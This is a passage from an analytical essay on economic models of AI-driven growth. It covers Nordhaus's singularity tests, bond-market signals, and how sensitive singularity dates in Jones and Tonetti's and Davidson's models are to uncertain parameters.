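History also gives a poor estimate of how strong the new loop would be. Kremer chooses values that fit both the ancient acceleration and modern steady growth, which in the notation used here are λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6. These imply returns to research of 2, six times the estimate of one third for the whole economy today. Most of the difference comes from what counts as research effort. Kremer counts everyone, and in his modern example population grows by 1% a year while technology grows by 2%. Studies that count researchers or research spending find much lower returns, because both have grown much faster than population.

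### A century and a half of steady growth

Growth in US income per person has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, as Jones emphasises, even as electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers transformed the economy. Sceptics infer that even the most important technologies don't raise the growth rate for long, and that AI may only keep it from falling. Jones and Tonetti's history of automation is one version of this argument.

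Optimists reply that the period of steady growth is short and began just after a large acceleration. By Kremer's figures, growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century. Trammell and Korinek call constant growth a recent historical anomaly. Electricity and computers made workers more productive, but the number of workers still depended on births. Optimists therefore think that growth with machines that help people is weak evidence of what would happen with machines that can replace them in every task.

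Both explanations predict growth of about 2% up to now, so past growth isn't evidence for one over the other. But it is a reason for caution about AI that does only part of people's work. Computers took over a great deal of calculation and clerical work without raising long-run growth, so an impressive new technology alone isn't enough evidence that growth will accelerate.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked in economic statistics for early signs that growth was accelerating. In his model, computers and software, which he calls information capital, keep improving and can replace labour. If the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is above one, information capital receives a growing share of income and the growth rate keeps rising. In one simulation, with σ at 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year,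 growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also soar because people and machines are still imperfect substitutes, although labour's share of income falls almost to zero.

The 2017 draft of Nordhaus's paper applies six tests to US data. Four gave negative or ambiguous results, and two were weakly positive. Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab has since adapted the tests in *Tracking the economic singularity*, which it updates every month. The table compares the draft's results with those from July 2026.

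| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's draft | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous | Not included |
| Faster productivity growth | Negative | Neutral |
| Rising capital share of income | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Negative | Not included |
| Rising share of information capital | Positive | One strong measure, two mild |
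| Rapid productivity growth that statistics miss | Negative | Not included |

Nordhaus defines the singularity as growth above 20% a year. In his simulation, growth reaches that rate when capital's share of income passes 80%. That share was about 40% in 2015 and had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that rate it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. By the same method, information capital would take more than a century to reach the threshold.

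He also used data on 89 categories of consumption since 1929 to test whether consumers shift their spending towards goods that get cheaper quickly. They shifted slightly away from these goods, a mild form of Baumol's cost disease that lowered growth by about 0.1% a year.

Nordhaus's conclusion that the singularity wasn't near was reasonable on this evidence, but his dates are weak forecasts. He extends past trends in a straight line, while the theory he is testing predicts that they will accelerate, so his method would give a late date even if the theory were right. The negative result for the ratio of capital to output is also less informative than it looks. Stanford dropped this test because a fully automated economy might produce increasing output from each unit of capital, which would lower the ratio.

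Stanford's version has 12 indicators, including electricity generation and real interest rates. Two show strong evidence of a transformation, four show mild evidence and six are neutral, including growth in output and productivity. Overall, the lab sees "no decisive evidence". The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research. Both continue trends that began before modern AI. The lab compares recent values with the level in 2010, so an indicator that has risen steadily since then can score highly without any recent change in its trend.

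### What interest rates can reveal

Unlike official statistics, which describe the past, bond prices depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high if investors expected AI to cause explosive growth or a catastrophe before a bond matured. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, and even less if they expect to die soon, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

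A standard equation for the real interest rate is

r = δ + ηg

where δ is the rate at which people discount the future, g is the expected growth of consumption and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If δ is 1% and η is one, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, while expected growth of 30% gives 31%. A yearly risk of extinction adds to δ. Real rates anywhere near 31% would be impossible to miss, so investors clearly don't regard imminent explosive growth as certain.

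Investors might still consider explosive growth possible. Suppose they see a 10% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 30% in five years and stay there. With the same δ and η, this raises the interest rate on a ten-year bond by only about 0.75 percentage points, because the bond's value depends mostly on the 90% chance of ordinary growth, in which people are poorer and extra money is worth more to them. A 10% chance of extinction within the ten years raises the rate by about 1.1 points. Government borrowing or a change in monetary policy can move rates by that much, so bond prices could reflect a substantial probability of either outcome without anyone being able to tell.

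In July 2026 Stanford's tracker rated the real interest rate on ten-year US government bonds as mild evidence of a transformation, because it was high but not clearly outside its historical range. Companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which could raise rates even if nobody expected growth to accelerate much.

Changes in rates just after AI news are easier to interpret, because other influences have less time to act. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. Yields should have risen if each release had made investors expect explosive growth or catastrophe sooner. In a simple economic model, the fall means investors lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme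 outcomes of either kind had become less likely. A release could have that effect if investors had expected a better AI model. The sample is small, though, and ends before AI agents came into wide use.

Expectations of explosive growth and of extinction would both raise interest rates, so even a clear rise in rates would not show which outcome investors expected. Share prices could help to distinguish them, because explosive growth could make some companies very profitable, while extinction would make all of them worthless. But higher interest rates also reduce the present value of future profits, so explosive growth might not raise share prices. Ten-year bond yields also provide little information about whether investors expect growth to accelerate sharply in the 2040s, as it does in both Roodman's curve and Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation.

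## How much the results depend on the numbers put in

Neither history nor bond prices show whether growth will accelerate in the coming decades, so forecasts depend mainly on the numbers that modellers put into their equations. Some of these numbers are so uncertain that a change well within the range of published estimates can move the predicted date of a singularity by decades or remove the singularity from the forecast.

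### Three calculations

In the software-only model, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the singularity comes after 1/((λ−β)·g0) years, where g0 is the initial growth rate. If algorithmic efficiency initially triples each year, g0 is about 1.1.

| λ−β | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.05 | 18 |
| Zero or less | Never |

With λ at one, raising β from 0.8 to 0.95 delays the singularity from 4.6 years to 18. Nobody can measure β that precisely. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year. If research effort has tripled every year and λ is one, efficiency growth of 2.5-fold or threefold implies no singularity. Growth of 3.5-fold implies one after about six and a half years, and 10-fold growth implies one after ten months.

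The second calculation concerns σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose tasks that account for a share s of spending become free, while the output of all other tasks stays the same. Total output is then multiplied by

(1−s)^(σ/(σ−1))

If s is a half, the results are as follows:

| σ | Output is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 512 |
| 1 | No limit |

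The models in the earlier sections use values of σ from 0.2 to 1, which covers nearly the whole table. The choice of σ matters less when AI does only a little of the work. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited software would add 0.7% to GDP if σ is 0.25 and 6% if it is 0.75. Unlimited cognitive work of all kinds would add 14% and 238% at the same two values. Economists who use different values can therefore agree fairly closely about the effects of today's AI but disagree widely about the effects of AI that does half of all work.

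The third calculation uses the condition for hyperbolic growth from Davidson and colleagues' paper (NBER 35155). To meet it, AI must do more than 13% of the work in every sector. If βH, the value of β for chips, were one instead of 0.2, the threshold would be 28%.

This threshold is much less sensitive than the dates in the first table, since a fivefold change in βH only doubles it. But the result of the paper's best-known simulation, in which AI does all software research and 5% of everything else, is easier to overturn. With the original values, the sum that must exceed one for a singularity to occur is 1.33. Raising βH to one reduces it to 1.13. If βS, the value for software, is also 1.2 instead of one, as the lowest estimate of efficiency growth implies, the sum falls to 0.96 and the simulation no longer reaches the singularity that was six years away.

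### How Jones and Tonetti's results have changed

Jones and Tonetti have revised their model several times since January 2026, so comparing the versions shows how much these choices matter within one framework. *Past Automation and Future AI*, the slides for their talk on 9 January, has the same main results as the paper dated 15 January. The next version, dated 29 March, has two simulations instead of one.

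| | January | March, past patterns continue | March, whole economy like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ between tasks | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Machines improve faster than people by | 5 points a year | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 1.4% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Strength of the loop | 1.40 | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Income in 2060 compared with steady growth | 19% higher | 13% higher | Infinite |
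| Singularity | About 2200 | Never | Around 2060 |

The table shows the case where people always have some task left, though their share of tasks shrinks towards zero. The January date comes from a simplified formula, which gives 178 years from 2020.

The main simulation reached a singularity in about 2200 in the first version, but never reached one in the version ten weeks later. The date of 2060 comes from a new scenario, not a revision of the 2200 estimate. The forecast for the next few decades changed much less. In both versions, if past patterns continue, income in 2060 is less than a fifth above its starting trend.

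Both versions share most inputs, including λ, β and the estimates of how many tasks machines did in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023. The most important change was to σ. A lower σ makes bottlenecks more severe, but it also changes how the model explains the past. People concentrating on fewer tasks contributes 3.4 points of growth a year if σ is 0.5 and 2.4 points if it is 0.3. The rest of the accounting has to change to match, and with the lower σ it implies that machines improved more slowly.

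In the January formulas, the date of the singularity depends heavily on σ. With every other input unchanged, the singularity never comes if σ is 0.3. It comes after about 690 years if σ is 0.4, 73 years if it is 0.6 and 28 years if it is 0.7. Jones and Tonetti point out that the loop becomes infinitely strong at a σ of about 0.82, well below the value of one at which the bottlenecks disappear.

In the March simulation of continued past patterns, the loop's strength is just below the threshold of one. It would exceed one if machines had improved 3.9 points a year faster than people instead of 3.6, or if β were 2.85 instead of three. The long-run growth rate of 19% a year is just as sensitive to small changes. It would be 9% if the loop's strength were 0.90 and 49% if it were 0.98.

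An apparent misprint in the March version has a larger effect than either of these changes. The paper gives 3.46 for a parameter that describes how quickly machines lose their advantage as tasks get harder. With this value, the paper's formula gives a loop strength of 1.13, which would produce a singularity. The stated strength of 0.95 requires 3.93, which is printed next to 3.46, so the two numbers were probably swapped.

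In the later figures that Bayesian Investor reports, σ is lower (0.2), yet growth in the fast simulation is faster. Lowering σ should slow growth, so Jones and Tonetti must have changed something else.

Their estimate of how much automation contributed to past growth has also changed. In the January slides, if automation had stopped in 1950, US business would have lost at least 134% of its growth in total factor productivity (TFP), meaning productivity would have fallen. In March the figure was 87%, or 57% with σ at 0.1. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of the economists' February talk, puts automation's contribution at "around half".

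Choosing between these figures would require measuring either the automation rate or σ separately; better data on growth would not be enough. The accounting in the January slides uses only the automation rate divided by 1−σ, so halving the automation rate has exactly the same effect on the estimates as lowering σ from 0.5 to zero. The accounting can still rule out some combinations. With σ at 0.75 and ChatGPT's figure for the automation rate, productivity apart from automation would have had to fall by 4.3% a year for seven decades, which is hard to believe.

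### Using ranges instead of single numbers

Modellers often handle uncertain inputs with a Monte Carlo analysis. They choose a range for each input, and a computer draws a random value from each range, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The result is a set of probabilities for different outcomes.

A single estimate of the singularity's date can hide a wide range of possible outcomes. The formula for the date is simple enough to calculate that range by hand. Suppose efficiency initially triples each year and λ−β is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3. The midpoint, 0.1, gives a singularity after 9.1 years. The full range gives a 30% chance of a singularity within five years, 23% between five and ten years, 23% later than that, and 25% that it never happens.

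Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, apply this method to a fuller model. They start from the point at which AI can do all AI research and keep the stock of chips fixed. Three inputs vary:

- Automation at first makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast.
- The returns to research, λ/β, start between 0.4 and 3.6.
- Software can become 10^6 to 10^16 times as efficient before it reaches its limits.

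Davidson and Houlden estimate a probability of about 60% that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about 20% that it would produce more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, including gains from better and more numerous chips. They warn readers not to trust the exact numbers.

These results are more informative than a single date, but they depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. If the values of λ/β are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, progress starts out accelerating in 58% of the runs, those where λ/β is above one. Halving both ends of the range lowers this to 27%, and the evidence on software is too weak to exclude either range. A Monte Carlo analysis shows what follows from the modellers' uncertainty, but more runs don't reduce that uncertainty.

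Other modellers let readers choose the numbers, as in *GATE*, or present a few contrasting cases. Jones and Tonetti report how their results change when they vary σ and the automation rate. They call their two March simulations extremes and say reality probably lies somewhere between them. The two simulations give readers some idea of the possible outcomes but not of how likely each one is.

### Measurement error

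Some inputs have a definite value that nobody outside the AI companies knows, such as how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside a laboratory or what share of its research budget goes to experiments. More data would narrow the range of estimates. Whitfill and Cunningham's calibration is loose partly because they lack these figures, and they hope to improve it as companies release more.

The historical automation rate is also measurable, but it is harder to measure because people can disagree about what counts as a task. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine their instructions to ChatGPT and repeat the exercise many times to calculate a margin of error. This will show how consistent ChatGPT's answers are, but not whether they are right, since the same mistake could appear every time. Historians could check a sample of the tasks against factory records.

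### Inputs that AI could change

Even a perfect measurement of the past can predict the future poorly if AI changes the quantity being measured. Coey thinks AI could change both λ and β, and argues for giving the last three to five years much more weight than their share of the data.

In the January version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti tested one such change by assuming that AI gives research productivity a one-time, permanent increase of 25%, on top of the automation already in the model. Income in 2040 is then 22% above its starting trend instead of 4%, and annual growth over the first 20 years is about one percentage point higher. They admit that the 25% figure is somewhat arbitrary. The March version drops this exercise and adds the computer-industry simulation.

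A rise in β over time could also prevent a singularity. Suppose that λ is one, β starts at 0.9, and efficiency initially grows threefold a year. If β stays constant, the singularity comes after 9.1 years. But if β rises by 0.02 with every doubling of efficiency, it reaches one after five doublings. Growth then peaks after a little under three years, at about a fifth above its initial rate, and slows down. A laboratory that measured β correctly at the start would therefore wrongly predict a singularity if it assumed that β would stay constant.

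A Monte Carlo analysis can include changes like these if the modellers let each input drift during a run. They would then also need a range for the drift, and past data provide very little evidence for choosing one.

### Equations outside the range of the data

Even if a model's parameters are correct and constant, its results can be wrong if its equation stops being valid. All of these models describe what happens when some input becomes thousands or millions of times as plentiful, which no economy has experienced with AI workers. The table compares two equations that give two inputs equal weight, one with σ at one and the other with σ at 0.5.

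| Increase in one input | Gain in output if σ is 1 | Gain in output if σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Doubling | 41% | 33% |
| Millionfold | 1,000 times | 2 times |

The first row covers ordinary year-to-year changes, where errors in the data would easily hide the difference. The forecasts depend on the last row. Both equations also assume that σ is the same at every scale. But firms might find the first half of human work easy to replace and the last tenth almost impossible, or they might reorganise production so that they no longer need the last tenth.

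Jones and Tonetti face this problem with the hardest tasks. They choose a curve that describes how machines' advantage over people falls from the easiest task to the hardest, and fit it to data from 1950 to 2023. Those data cover only tasks that machines have already taken over, so no statistical test on them could show where the curve ends. They therefore run the model with three different endings, which is more candid than choosing one. The three versions produce very different long-run growth.

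They also assume a fixed list of tasks. New tasks raise output in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, but here an extra task could easily lower it, because it would be one more thing production can't do without. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which people invent new kinds of goods. They report that it makes many of the same predictions but is much more complicated, and leave it for future research.

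### Illustration and prediction

Modellers can reply that they built their models to make assumptions explicit and show which ones the conclusion depends on, not to predict dates. This is a good defence of much of the work. Few people would have guessed that automating chip research could matter five times as much as automating the same share of ordinary production, or that a loop well above full strength could still take decades to have much effect. Cunningham and colleagues' model led directly to a list of data that companies could publish. Whitfill and Cunningham use it to organise what they don't know. They list several shortages that could end an acceleration, find the evidence for none of them overwhelming, and conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

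A shared model can also help people find out why they disagree. The Bayesian Investor post traces nearly all of its disagreement with Jones to one input, the date when general-purpose robots arrive. The post doesn't run the model with an earlier date, so its claim that this would produce much faster growth is untested. Still, it is easier to make progress on the question of when robots will be able to rewire a house than on whether growth will explode.

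Critics can answer that people remember the dates and forget the conditions. The January paper says on its first page that it is "very preliminary" and that "the numbers will change". It also says that AI-driven acceleration will raise output by only 4% by 2040. The blog Marginal Revolution quoted Jones and Tonetti's abstract and included the warning. Jones reused the January charts in a February talk. On 11 March, Coey cited the 4% figure and an explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100 as examples of what economists expect, but didn't mention that the results were preliminary. Less than three weeks later, the new version of the paper included one simulation with no explosion and another in which income becomes infinite around 2060.

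The criticism is right about the dates. "Infinite income around 2060" sounds like a finding about the economy, but it mostly restates an assumption about how fast machines will improve, and the warnings don't help readers who miss them. The criticism is weaker about results that hold under large changes in the inputs, such as the modest gains by 2060 in both of Jones and Tonetti's simulations based on past patterns. Those results are useful to anyone who accepts that AI will resemble past automation, but they can't show whether it will.

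This defence also has a limit, because a model can only show the importance of things it contains. Davidson and colleagues' main condition sets σ to one, so it can't show how much bottlenecks matter. Jones and Tonetti use a single stock of ideas, which prevents their model from showing what happens if software improves much faster than everything else. Each paper's list of what to measure therefore omits something that is decisive in the other's model.

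Modellers could make their results harder to misread by reporting how much each input would have to change to reverse the conclusion. In the March simulation of past patterns, machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people. If that gap were 3.9 points, the long-run result would be a singularity instead of steady growth. Readers can learn much more about the forecast from that comparison than from the figure of 19% a year.
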